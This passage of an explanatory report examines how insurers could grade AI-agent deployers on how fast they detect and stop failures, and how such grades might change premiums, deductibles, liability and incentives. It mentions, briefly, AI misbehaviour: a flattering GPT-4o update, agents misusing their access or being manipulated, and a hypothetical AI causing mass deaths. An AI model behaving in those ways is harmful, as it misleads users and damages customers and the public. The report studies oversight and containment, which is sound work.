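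An insurer that grades deployers itself has a strong reason to grade accurately but little reason to share its grades. A deployer might then have to pass a different inspection for each quote. Separate grades would also make it harder to learn whether grading works, because each insurer would see only its own customers' losses.

Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco startup, plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk with its own money. If Harbor pays for failures itself, it has a more direct incentive than AIUC. But its $10 million in funding would barely cover one claim at Testudo's limit, so it would need a larger insurer's support to sell much cover. It would also make a poor general grader, because it would have a commercial reason to prefer companies that use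 its monitoring.

### Grading from outside

Cybersecurity ratings offer a cheaper model. Firms such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard scan for weaknesses visible from the internet, including outdated software and badly configured servers, and convert them into a score. They don't need the rated company's permission. Insurers pay for these scans. Trout and colleagues write that a scan can assess an applicant in minutes, which has helped insurers cover more small businesses.

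Some evidence suggests that outside information predicts breaches. *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) trained a model on 258 externally visible features of organizations' networks and tested it against reported incidents from 2013 and 2014. The model flagged 90 percent of the organizations that had an incident and 10 percent of those that didn't. In 2022 the broker Marsh McLennan also found a statistically significant correlation between Bitsight's ratings and cybersecurity incidents. Bitsight publicized that result and benefits from it, but a broker has its own reasons to want reliable ratings.

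Even an accurate rating can be unfair to individual companies. Suppose 20 of 1,000 companies will have a breach. A model with the accuracy that Liu and colleagues reported would flag 18 of them, along with 98 companies that won't have one. Only about 16 percent of the flagged companies would be breached, compared with 0.2 percent of the others. An insurer would find that difference very useful for setting prices, but a customer who treated every flagged company as unsafe would be wrong about most of them.

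Outside scans would work less well for AI agents. A grader could try to get a refund it wasn't owed from a retailer's public chatbot, but it couldn't tell whether anyone noticed the attempt, and it couldn't see the agents that order stock or pay suppliers. Scans might be enough to decide which small deployers need an inspection, but companies with dangerous agents would still have to let a grader in.

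### Access, publication and appeals

A refund agent's logs may contain customers' names, payment details and complaints. The grader could read them on the deployer's own computers and take away only test results. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that deeper access involves security risks and extra work, and suggest that insurers reward it with meaningfully lower premiums.

Deployers will also worry about what insurers do with the evidence. If an insurer could search a grader's files for grounds to refuse a claim, companies would have a reason to record less. The grader could give insurers the scores and keep the underlying logs confidential unless a claim or suspected fraud required them. AIUC suggests using the same evidence to prepare different levels of detail for boards, supervisors, auditors and business partners. A contract can't keep everything secret, though, because a court might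 order a company to hand over the results of a failed shutdown drill.

Publishing a deployer's class would help its customers, but publishing every item could help attackers, for example by revealing that nobody is on duty after midnight. A public register could list the class, the agents it covers and the date of the last test, but not the specific weaknesses. The date matters because, as Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, an AIUC-1 certificate reflects the annual audit and not the latest quarterly retest. Insurers should also see every grade a deployer received in the past year, because otherwise the deployer could hide the bad ones.

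Deployers need a way to correct mistakes in their grades. In 2017 the US Chamber of Commerce published principles for cybersecurity ratings. Under these principles, rated companies have a right to challenge their scores and supply corrections, and buying a rating firm's services shouldn't affect a company's rating. Both rules would suit AI grades, but appeals would have to be fast, because an AI test could be out of date after the nine months Atlanta had to respond to its threatened downgrade.

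A factual dispute, such as one over when the first alarm reached the staff, should be easy to settle from the logs. If the deployer wants to repeat a test, the grader should count both results, since otherwise the deployer could keep paying for tests until it got a good result by chance.

### Liability and antitrust

A wrong grade can hurt the deployer, its insurer or its customers. In 2017, about nine years after the financial crisis, Moody's paid nearly $864 million to settle with the US Justice Department and several states over its pre-crisis ratings. A small AI grader might no longer exist after that long, or might have far too little money to pay such a large penalty.

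Graders should be liable for negligence, such as reporting a drill that never took place, and should be required to carry their own insurance. They should not be liable for every failure at a company they graded well. A deployer that catches 95 percent of planted faults will still miss some real ones, and a grader that had to pay for those would probably refuse to grade any deployer with a dangerous agent.

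US antitrust law also limits what insurers can do together. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts the business of insurance from most federal antitrust law where states regulate it, but the exemption doesn't cover boycotts, coercion or intimidation. Insurers can lawfully share a lot of information under this system. ISO's fire classes fit it fairly well because ISO supplies the grade and each insurer sets its own premium.

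Insurers would take a greater legal risk if they agreed to refuse cover to every deployer without a particular certificate. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California*, several states accused insurers, reinsurers (which insure insurers) and ISO of conspiring to restrict liability cover for businesses. They alleged, among other things, that reinsurers had agreed not to support policies with terms they disliked. In 1993 the Supreme Court allowed some of the boycott claims to proceed. Trout and colleagues suggest that reinsurers encourage insurers to recognize certain AI standards, possibly as a minimum requirement for insurance. A reinsurer that did this on its own would take much less legal risk than a group that agreed to do it.

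Writing the standard can also cause antitrust problems. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a National Fire Protection Association meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the manufacturers were not immune from an antitrust suit. Companies that sell AI agents or monitoring tools could try something similar with a grading schedule. The body that writes the schedule could make this harder by limiting each industry's votes, publishing its reasons for each requirement and accepting any tool that passes the same test.

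## How could a grade change the price of AI liability insurance?

A good protection grade could lower a deployer's premium only if its insurer charges separately for AI risk, and in late 2026 few insurers do. Most insurance against AI losses comes from older policies that don't mention AI, which Trout and colleagues call silent coverage. They write that, as of March 2026, silent coverage accounted for more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents. An insurer that hasn't asked which customers use agents can hardly give a discount to the ones that control their agents well.

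### From silent coverage to exclusions

Insurers are trying to end silent coverage, mostly by excluding AI. Lyons (2026) points out in *Arising Out of AI?* that they had a similar problem with hacking about twenty years ago. AI worries them partly because one error can repeat quickly. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated camera system on a production line, which could approve thousands of defective products before anyone noticed.

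ISO, which grades fire departments, also writes the standard wording for many US liability policies. Its optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, lists three forms that insurers can attach to general liability policies, which cover businesses that injure other people or damage their property:

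- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work

The forms define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. The definition includes AI agents, because they run on language models. Trout and colleagues object that it lumps agents together with simpler systems that produce text or an image and then wait.

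The exclusions are also broad because they apply to any claim arising "out of" generative AI. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes (2026) describes a contractor who uses AI for only one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer might not have to pay.

Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level regulatory filings of such exclusions up to July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. An insurer that files in ten states presumably counts ten times, and it doesn't have to attach the exclusion to every policy. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reported in September that most insurers' policies were still silent on AI.

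A few insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI, with limits of up to about $50 million. Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest deployments will need ten to a hundred times as much coverage. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* describes the total premium for such policies as "immaterial." The reinsurer Munich Re has since 2018 sold a policy that pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. According to the article, Beazley is the insurer behind the ElevenLabs policy.

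Technology companies can instead add AI cover to an ordinary policy for professional mistakes. The insurer then sets the premium from revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, so a company that can stop its agent in five minutes pays the same as one that needs a day.

### What deployers can be liable for

A deployer may have to pay compensation if its agent gives customers false information, leaks personal data, discriminates against job applicants, defames someone or causes an injury. The victim can't sue the agent, because the law treats AI as property, as *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains.

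In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the 2024 case about the invented refund policy, the airline suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. That is a trivial sum for an insurer, but if the chatbot had misled 10,000 customers in the same way, the airline could have owed about C$6.5 million.

In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. It now covers AI and other software, as well as psychological harm, according to the law firm Covington (2025). Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. By June, only about a third had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

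The directive matters most to companies that sell an agent under their own brand. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that these companies will be liable for harm to people, even if they are not at fault, but not for money the agent loses. A customer wrongly refused a refund would therefore have to rely on other law. Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) reports that the EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability and that its lawmakers disagreed in October about whether to revive the idea.

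### Where a grade fits in the premium

Trout and colleagues suggest this formula for the price of AI insurance:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

| Term | What it measures | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Average cost of a failure | Past incidents, deliberate attacks on the system |
| Probability | How often the agent fails for a given amount of use | Performance evaluations |
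| Exposure | How much the deployer uses the agent | Records from the model provider |
| System specifications | Features that make losses more or less likely | Technical inspection |
| Sector | How costly mistakes are in the deployer's industry | Claims in that industry |
| Accumulation loading | Extra charge for losses that strike many customers at once | Catastrophe scenarios |

Insurers can estimate the severity of some AI losses from incidents that don't involve AI. For instance, a chatbot that reproduces a copyrighted article exposes its owner to much the same claim as an employee who copies it. Insurers usually measure exposure by revenue, but this is crude, because a large company might use one agent to summarize internal documents while a small one might run hundreds that deal with customers.

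Trout and colleagues don't say exactly where their proposed composite score would enter the formula, but they may have meant to put it under system specifications, where they mention local fire protection. A protection grade belongs mainly in severity, because it measures how quickly a deployer responds after a failure has begun. An attack on the agent can show the worst thing it might do in a single action, and the grade indicates how long it could keep doing it.

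The insurer would have to avoid counting the same safeguard twice. If it has already lowered its severity estimate because the deployer can shut its agent down quickly, it shouldn't give another discount for the shutdown system under system specifications. A good response may also slightly reduce the number of claims, since people might not pursue a claim over a mistake that the deployer reverses within minutes.

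### The refund agent's premium

The two retailers with failing refund agents show how much a grade could matter. In the original example they lost their own money, which liability insurance wouldn't cover. Suppose instead that each agent wrongly refuses $10,000 in refunds an hour and that the retailer has to compensate every customer. The slow retailer takes six and a half hours to detect and stop the failure, so it owes $65,000. The fast one takes an hour and owes $10,000.

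Each retailer averages 0.2 such failures a year. Each also has $5,000 a year in expected losses that the grade doesn't affect, such as those from an email that reveals a customer's details to a stranger. The insurer keeps 30 percent of the premium for expenses and profit, so it divides the expected losses by 0.7 to set the premium.

| Per year | Slow retailer | Fast retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from wrongly refused refunds | $13,000 | $2,000 |
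| Other expected losses | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $18,000 | $7,000 |
| Premium | $25,700 | $10,000 |

The fast retailer pays 61 percent less. If each retailer's other expected losses were $50,000 a year instead of $5,000, the fast retailer would pay only about 17 percent less, because response time would affect a much smaller part of the premium. The formula has no separate term for these other losses, so an insurer would have to apply it to each kind of failure and add up the results.

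These premiums assume that the grade always identifies the fast retailer correctly. Suppose half of all retailers are fast and half are slow, and the grader is equally likely to misjudge either kind. A good grade would then be worth less:

| Retailers graded correctly | Premium with a good grade | Premium with a poor grade | Discount for a good grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10,000 | $25,700 | 61% |
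| 90% | $11,600 | $24,100 | 52% |
| 70% | $14,700 | $21,000 | 30% |
| 50% | $17,900 | $17,900 | None |

At 70 percent accuracy, a fast retailer with a good grade pays $4,700 more than it should, because three in ten of the retailers with that grade are slow. At 50 percent, the grades are no better than chance. A fast retailer therefore benefits financially when its competitors are graded strictly.

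### Setting discounts with few claims

Nobody yet knows how accurate such a grade would be. An Insurance Thought Leadership article argues that insurers need an observable measure that correlates with the frequency and cost of losses, but its writer had not seen anyone demonstrate one publicly. The article quotes the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded in June 2026 that current AI evaluations "were not designed for underwriting."

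An insurer can convert a response time into dollars by multiplying the hours by the hourly loss, but it has no obvious way to convert most test scores. It still has to find out whether a company that stops its agent within an hour in a drill would do so in a real emergency.

Insurers could start with expert judgment, as they did with fire grades. Nuclear insurers also had very little loss data, yet Trout and colleagues write that by the 1970s these insurers were estimating the risk of incidents with remarkable accuracy. They partly credit the insurers' on-site inspections and engineering staff. For AI, an experienced team might estimate that deployers in the best class would have losses 40 percent below average, then adjust that figure using the results of drills and planted faults.

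As claims come in, the insurer can give them more weight, using the credibility formula that VonSeggern and colleagues applied to fire insurance. Suppose the insurer expects the best class to have losses at 60 percent of the average, but its actual losses are 90 percent of the average. After 27 claims, the weight on claims (Z) is about 0.2 and the new estimate is 66 percent. After 171 claims the estimate is 75 percent, and after 683 the insurer relies entirely on the claims. The 683 figure comes from home fires, and AI insurers would probably need more claims if the cost of AI failures varies more widely.

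An insurer with 1,000 well-graded deployers, each with 0.2 failures a year, would get about 200 claims a year. Collecting 683 claims would take almost three and a half years, and by then most of the deployers would have replaced their agents several times. If the insurer counted only the latest year's claims, Z would stay at about 0.54 and the original estimate would keep nearly half the weight, so the insurer would have to keep updating that estimate with new tests.

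Ten insurers of that size could collect 683 claims in about four months if they shared their data. Public incident databases wouldn't be an adequate substitute because, according to Trout and colleagues, these databases rarely give the cost of an incident in dollars. But ten such insurers would need 10,000 well-graded customers, and the market is far smaller than that.

### Discounts in nuclear and cyber insurance

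Insurers in other fields already charge safer customers less. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers' premiums have differed by up to about 40 percent depending on what engineers found at a plant. Cyber insurers routinely give discounts of up to 25 percent for excellent security, such as reliable backups and a second login step. Both figures are maximums, so typical differences are presumably smaller.

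In the refund example, an insurer would arrive at a 40 percent discount if the grade were right about 78 percent of the time, and a 25 percent discount if it were right about 66 percent. This suggests that the 61 percent discount is too optimistic for a new, untested grade. We can't infer from the example how accurate nuclear or cyber inspections are, because those insurers cover different risks.

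Nuclear insurers have few enough customers to study each plant closely. Cyber insurance is closer to the AI market in the number and variety of its customers, and its history shows that applicants' answers can be unreliable. According to Insurance Thought Leadership, many applicants said they used a second login step when they had not set it up properly. Insurers began to check these answers only after a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021.

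An AI insurer couldn't reuse the cyber discounts unchanged, because good security may do little to stop an agent that misuses its own legitimate access. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92 percent of AI incidents. The article is about Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence to AI underwriters, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

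### When one fault hits many deployers

An insurer can learn little about accumulation risk from a deployer's grade. Three model providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) supply more than 80 percent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so a fault in one popular model could affect thousands of deployers on the same day. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and withdrew it about a week later. That fault was fairly mild, but it reached customers through no mistake of their own.

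Suppose an insurer charges 1,000 fast retailers $10,000 a year each, or $10 million in total. If their failures are independent, the insurer should expect about 200 failures costing $2 million in total, and would very rarely pay more than $2.4 million. Now suppose 400 of the retailers use the same model, and a bad update makes all their agents refuse refunds at once. Even if each retailer stops its agent within an hour, the insurer owes $4 million for that hour alone.

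The fast response is still valuable, because 400 slow retailers would owe $26 million. But a shared fault could also slow down the fast retailers. Some of them may use the same model to monitor the agent, so the update could disable their alarms as well. Others may depend on an outside specialist who gets hundreds of emergency calls at once. A grader could test for the first problem by checking whether the monitoring still works when the agent's model fails.

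If the $26 million loss had a one-in-twenty chance of happening each year, it would add only $1,300 to each retailer's expected loss. But the insurer would need enough capital or reinsurance every year to pay the $26 million if it happened, and the accumulation loading has to cover the cost of that too. The loading should depend mostly on which models and cloud services a deployer shares with the insurer's other customers, so two retailers with the same grade could reasonably pay different amounts.

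City fire grades have an advantage over grades for AI deployers, because one fire department protects all the buildings that a large fire could reach. AI deployers don't share a responder in the same way. The closest equivalent is the model provider, which can withdraw a faulty update for every deployer that uses it, so insurers may need to grade providers' response times separately.

Trout and colleagues think accumulation risk is still low or manageable. Model providers offer several models, and many companies that build applications keep another provider's model ready as a backup. Insurers also set low limits and exclude some failures that begin with the model provider. These exclusions can be hard to enforce because someone has to work out whether the model or the deployer's own settings caused the loss. That may require rerunning the agent's instructions on the model alone, which is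 impossible if nobody kept them. The logs needed for a protection grade would help settle such disputes.

Courts can also create accumulation risk. One appeals court ruling that expanded deployers' liability would raise losses for thousands of policyholders at once, no matter how quickly they could stop their agents.

### Deductibles, limits and eligibility

An insurer can use a grade to change a policy's terms as well as its price. For example, it might give the slow retailer a $50,000 deductible. The insurer would then pay only $15,000 of each $65,000 failure, and if its other expected losses stayed the same, it could reduce the premium from $25,700 to about $11,400. The slow retailer's premium would be nearly as low as the fast one's, but it would have to pay $50,000 each time its agent failed. This works only if the retailer can afford the deductible, since otherwise its customers might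 not be paid.

A grade could also help determine the limit, the most an insurer will pay. If a payment company's agent could cause $1 million of harm an hour, the loss would probably be about $500,000 for a company with a proven response time of 30 minutes, but could reach $10 million for one that takes ten hours to respond. An insurer might offer a higher limit when it has less reason to expect a claim for the full amount.

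In the current market, a grade might be most useful for deciding who gets AI cover at all. ISO's exclusions are optional, so an insurer could leave them off for any deployer above a certain class. That would give deployers a reason to get graded even if insurers didn't yet trust the grade enough to base a discount on it. It would also make crossing that cutoff very valuable, which would encourage the kind of point-chasing that happened with fire grades.

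Trout and colleagues note that a lapsed certificate can give an insurer grounds to dispute a claim, so deployers would have to check the terms of their policies. A protection grade could lapse whenever a deployer changed its model, and the policy should state what happens to coverage if it does. Temporarily lowering the coverage limit would be fairer than leaving the deployer uninsured while it waits for a new test.

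### Grades in court

A legislature could make a good grade a legal defense. Trout and colleagues cite cybersecurity laws in Ohio and Utah, which can protect a company from some lawsuits over a data breach if its security program follows a recognized standard. A similar law for AI could protect deployers graded Class 3 or better, for example. Insurers would then expect to pay fewer claims and could lower these deployers' premiums further.

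A legislature could write a bad schedule into law and be slow to correct it. A legal defense would also cost the victims money. A customer harmed by a Class 3 deployer might get nothing, while a customer harmed in the same way by a Class 4 deployer could win in court, even if the two companies' scores differed by only one point.

Without such a law, a good grade would help a US deployer in court but almost never decide a case by itself. Trout and colleagues expect American courts to refer to NIST's AI risk framework more often than to ISO/IEC 42001, partly because NIST's is free and comes from a government body. The publishers of a grading schedule could improve its standing in court by making it free and explaining how it relates to NIST's framework. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat an AI system's safety features as evidence of whether the people behind it took reasonable care.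 This could help or hurt a deployer.

A poor grade could be damaging evidence in a negligence suit. US courts often decide whether a company was negligent by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented, a test known as the Hand formula. If the slow retailer had responded as quickly as the fast one, it would have avoided $55,000 in harm per failure, or $11,000 a year on average. The retailer would look negligent if it could have achieved this by paying an on-call employee $4,000 a year, but if the employee would have cost $30,000 a year, it would have a good argument that the precaution wasn't worth the money. The customers' lawyers could find much of what they needed for this calculation in the grader's report, which would also prove that the retailer knew about the problem.

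Some companies would therefore rather not be graded. Trout and colleagues describe evidence from cyber insurance that companies and their insurers have suppressed investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Insurers have a similar reason not to inspect their customers too closely. A writer for Insurance Thought Leadership who worked at a cyber insurance firm says that an insurer that finds a weakness in a customer's network and does nothing about it may itself be sued.

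Lawmakers could keep all grading reports out of court, but people harmed by an agent would then lose some of their best evidence. As a compromise, lawmakers could protect a poor result for a limited time, such as 90 days, to let the deployer fix the problem and retake the test. If a retailer still had nobody on call after 90 days, the poor result could be used against it in court.

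## Would priced grades reduce harm from AI?

The argument for pricing a deployer's protection grade has four steps:

1. The deployer has to pay for the harm its AI systems cause.
2. It buys insurance, which takes over most of that cost and leaves it with less reason to be careful.
3. The insurer charges less for a better grade, which gives the deployer a reason to be careful again.
4. The measures that improve the grade reduce harm.

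If any of these steps fails, companies could pay for inspections and collect discounts without making anybody safer.

### From liability to less harm

The Institute for Law & AI (2025) warned in comments on a California draft report about frontier AI that insurance "likely will not work without liability." Even a deployer that is legally liable may rarely have to pay, because many victims never make a claim.

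In the pricing example, a fast response prevented $11,000 of harm a year. If only one customer in ten claims the money, insured losses fall by $1,100 a year and the premium by about $1,600. The retailer would then lose money by paying an on-call employee $4,000 a year.

Better detection can increase claims, because a retailer that tells customers about its mistakes will have to pay people who might never have noticed them. An insurer that cared only about its own claims would have a reason to remove the points for prompt notification from the illustrative schedule.

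The grade also has to be accurate. With a perfect grade, the retailer would save $15,700 a year on its premium by becoming fast. If the grader is right only 70 percent of the time, a good grade lowers the premium by $6,300, and becoming fast raises the retailer's chance of getting one from 30 to 70 percent, for an expected saving of about $2,500 a year. A retailer with no insurance and enough money to pay its customers would save $11,000 from the same improvement. So a company with insurance and an inaccurate grade can have less reason to be careful than one with no insurance. At 90 percent accuracy, the expected saving is about $10,000, which restores most of the lost incentive.

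Some evidence from other fields suggests that the last two steps can work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites a study of US drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than others, and they became 30 percent safer once they were monitored. The study is useful because it separates the change in their driving from the tendency of safer drivers to sign up.

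Anesthesiology is another encouraging case. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began to pool confidential claims and work out safer practices. According to Trout and colleagues, doctors who adopted these practices paid 15 to 25 percent less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Many observers give the project much of the credit, although drugs and equipment presumably improved too. The evidence from fire ratings is weaker, because the better classes in Michigan didn't consistently have smaller losses.

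### Can insurers do a regulator's job?

Legal scholars disagree about how often insurers make their customers safer. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Ben-Shahar and Logue present insurance as a possible substitute for some government safety rules. In a condensed version for the Cato Institute, they argue that government regulators don't usually have better information than others and aren't paid for performance, but an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money. They give home insurance as an example. Most buyers can't tell how well a house would survive a storm or a fire, so an insurer that can tell can encourage better construction.

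In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist apply this reasoning to AI. They credit Benjamin Franklin with solving Philadelphia's fire crisis through insurance that rewarded safer building. All three have worked for AIUC, which would benefit if policymakers agreed with them.

Abraham and Schwarcz (2022) are much more skeptical. As Trout summarizes one of their objections, an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a competitor, which can charge a lower premium because it didn't pay for the improvement. The public also gains nothing if an insurer merely cancels out the carelessness that its own policy encouraged. A common grade would weaken the objection about competitors, because all insurers would share the cost of inspections, as they do with ISO's fire classes.

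Cyber insurance is the most relevant test so far. Schwarcz and Wolff discuss it in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), which summarizes a paper they released that August. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to help the cyber insurance market grow. Officials hoped companies would improve their security to get cheaper cover, much as building owners install sprinklers. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little for security. Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry because they couldn't tell from their questionnaires whether a company had set up its protections properly, so a company that improved its security often paid the same as before.

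In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers often reduce their customers' liability instead of the risk of harm. The lawyers insurers bring in after an incident sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, so insurers can't learn which ones work.

A grade based on timed drills would address the problem with questionnaires. Schwarcz and Wolff also describe commercial pressure from brokers and clients to keep assessments quick and unobtrusive, and the grade wouldn't remove that. An insurer that ignored the grade could win customers who dislike inspections. Fire insurers have less of this problem because a building's owner doesn't have to do anything to get the city's class.

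Trout replies that premiums aren't an insurer's only tool. For instance, many cyber insurers now refuse to cover companies that have no second login step. Even a crude premium based on size can discourage a company from using AI on a larger scale than it should. This second point does less to support grades, because a premium based on size gives a deployer no reason to respond faster.

Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers could manage crashes involving autonomous vehicles, because these crashes are visible and may be frequent enough to produce good data. For most other AI risks, they want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests. Insurers could use the same information to improve a grading schedule, so these requirements are compatible with priced grades.

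### Trout's test, applied to deployers

Trout proposes asking two questions about each kind of accident. The first is why companies would take too little care even without insurance. They may have too few assets to pay their victims, face competitors who spend less on safety, be overconfident or expect the government to rescue them. If there is no such problem, insurers have nothing to correct. The second question is whether insurers will make enough effort to correct the problem, which depends on the customer, the risk, the type of insurer and how insurers compete. Insurance reduces harm on balance only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

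Trout applies the test to the companies that develop the most advanced models and finds the greatest potential in rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Trout finds less in small, frequent accidents, or in those that hurt a company's own customers, because customers can go elsewhere. Trout's examples of small accidents include a consumer suffering minor harm after taking an AI model's bad advice. Many failures by deployers are of this kind.

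Two deployers would come out of the test quite differently:

| Question | Small retailer with a refund agent | Large payment company |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed? | Mostly its own customers | Customers, other businesses and the public |
| How large are the losses? | Usually small | Occasionally enormous |
| Could it pay for them? | Perhaps not | Usually, except after a catastrophe |
| Would an insurer study it closely? | Probably not | More likely |

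Customers put less pressure on a company when they can't judge its safety, and shoppers don't know how long a retailer takes to stop a faulty agent. They could learn this from a published class. For routine failures, the class might affect a business's choice of supplier more than it affects the supplier's insurance premium.

Insurers are unlikely to make much effort for small deployers. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention, while today's dedicated AI policies stop at about $50 million. The cost of testing is another obstacle, since AIUC's certification costs five to six figures and could easily use up the $15,700 that the retailer would save each year with a perfect grade.

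Environmental insurance shows a similar pattern. Trout cites studies in which insurance for small, frequent pollution had little benefit or even increased pollution, while insurance for large accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, seems to have reduced harm. This suggests first grading the deployers that could do the most damage.

Trout also considers a law that would require many developers and deployers to carry insurance with limits of about $100 million, and expects it to achieve little because insurers would spread their attention across many companies and wait for claims, while the largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries. Trout would instead require a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion in cover for specific catastrophes. A common grading schedule would make it cheaper to assess many deployers, but each one would still need its own tests,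 whereas one inspection of a fire department serves a whole city.

### What cyber insurers' losses can prove

Trout and colleagues are more optimistic about cyber insurance than Schwarcz and Wolff. They point to the loss ratios (losses divided by premiums collected) of the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups from 2018 to 2024. The quarter of insurers with the lowest ratios consistently stayed more than 20 percent below the market average. During a surge in ransomware, the gap between them and the quarter with the highest ratios grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that careful underwriting and help with security led to fewer and smaller claims.

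But an insurer can have a low loss ratio without making anybody safer. An insurer that pays $5 million in claims has a loss ratio of 50 percent if it collects $10 million in premiums, and 25 percent if it collects $20 million. An insurer can also lower its ratio by turning away badly protected companies. Those companies then buy insurance elsewhere or go without, and criminals can still attack them.

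Luck matters too, because a ranking by loss ratio puts the luckiest insurers near the top. Suppose all 20 were equally good, with an expected loss ratio of 50 percent and a standard deviation of 20 points due to chance. The five with the lowest ratios would still average about 26 percent and the five with the highest about 74, a gap of almost 50 points. The wider gap in 2020 isn't strong evidence of skill either, because if ransomware had raised every insurer's losses by 40 percent, a gap of 53 points would have grown to 74.

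Trout and colleagues also cite a survey of German businesses. Cyber losses at insured companies rose by about 70 percent over four years, compared with 250 percent across the economy. This is better evidence than the loss ratios because it measures only losses, so higher premiums can't explain the difference. But insurers' choice of customers still could. Suppose insured companies' losses would also have risen by 250 percent, from $100 million to $350 million, but insurers dropped the customers responsible for half of the $350 million. The remaining losses would be $175 million, an increase of only 75 percent, even though no company had become safer.

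A more convincing study would follow the same companies before and after they bought insurance and compare them with similar companies that didn't. Even a large improvement would have had a limited effect on the whole economy, because insurance covers only 1 to 10 percent of cyber losses, according to Trout and colleagues.

### Where the comparison with fire breaks down

A better fire department protects uninsured buildings as well as insured ones, but a deployer's response team protects mainly the deployer's own operations, so each company has to improve separately. Stopping an agent early can still protect outsiders. Trout and colleagues compare a failure that passes between different companies' agents to a fire that spreads from building to building.

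Attackers, unlike fires, also adapt to the defenses against them. They might strike when nobody is on duty, or learn what sets off an alarm and avoid it. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that such changes in tactics made old data a poor guide for cyber insurers, many of whom doubled or tripled premiums after the ransomware surge surprised them. Yet they also note that AI can cause harm through simple malfunctions, while cyber incidents are almost always deliberate. The cause of a failure matters less for containment than for detection. An employee who can switch off a refund agent can stop it whether a criminal has manipulated it or it has misread its instructions. A grader would have to keep changing the faults it plants to keep the detection score meaningful.

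Anesthesiologists could also learn what worked from years of claims, but AI agents change too quickly for that, however often a grader inspects them. The best reply is that a faster response limits the loss whichever model fails, so insurers don't need years of claims to see its value.

Some harm, such as a leak of patient records, is complete before anyone can respond, so containing it is almost the same as preventing it. A grade that covered only the response would be nearly useless for such harm. A grading schedule can still reward limits that the deployer sets in advance, but it should not let a quick shutdown make up for missing limits.

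Finally, many deployers may have no AI insurance, so a good grade could not lower their premiums. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI, and describes the industry as "regulating by withdrawal."

Other deployers won't want insurance because they have too little to lose. Suppose a payment company has $1 million in assets and its agent can do $1 million of harm an hour. If the company stops the agent after five hours instead of ten, it prevents $5 million in harm, but its owners lose their $1 million either way. They would gain more by making the failure less likely. Economists cited by Trout have found that a company with few assets may even spend too much on making accidents less likely, but not on making them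 smaller.

Requiring $10 million in insurance would help, because the insurer would then have to pay for all ten hours and could charge lower premiums for a faster response. Even without a law, large customers could require this insurance in their contracts. Insurance would not work for the most extreme harms. An article in Noema gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, which would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Beyond that point, the company has no financial reason to prevent further harm. The article recommends punitive damages, which a court can add to ordinary compensation.

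### Less prevention and riskier deployment

A company that gets better at containing failures has less to gain from preventing them. Suppose a $3,000-a-year filter would halve the number of refund failures. It would save the slow retailer $6,500 a year, so it's worth buying. The fast retailer would save only $1,000 and would reasonably decide against it. This isn't a problem in itself, because wrongly refused refunds still cost customers less at the fast retailer without the filter ($2,000 a year) than at the slow one with it ($6,500).

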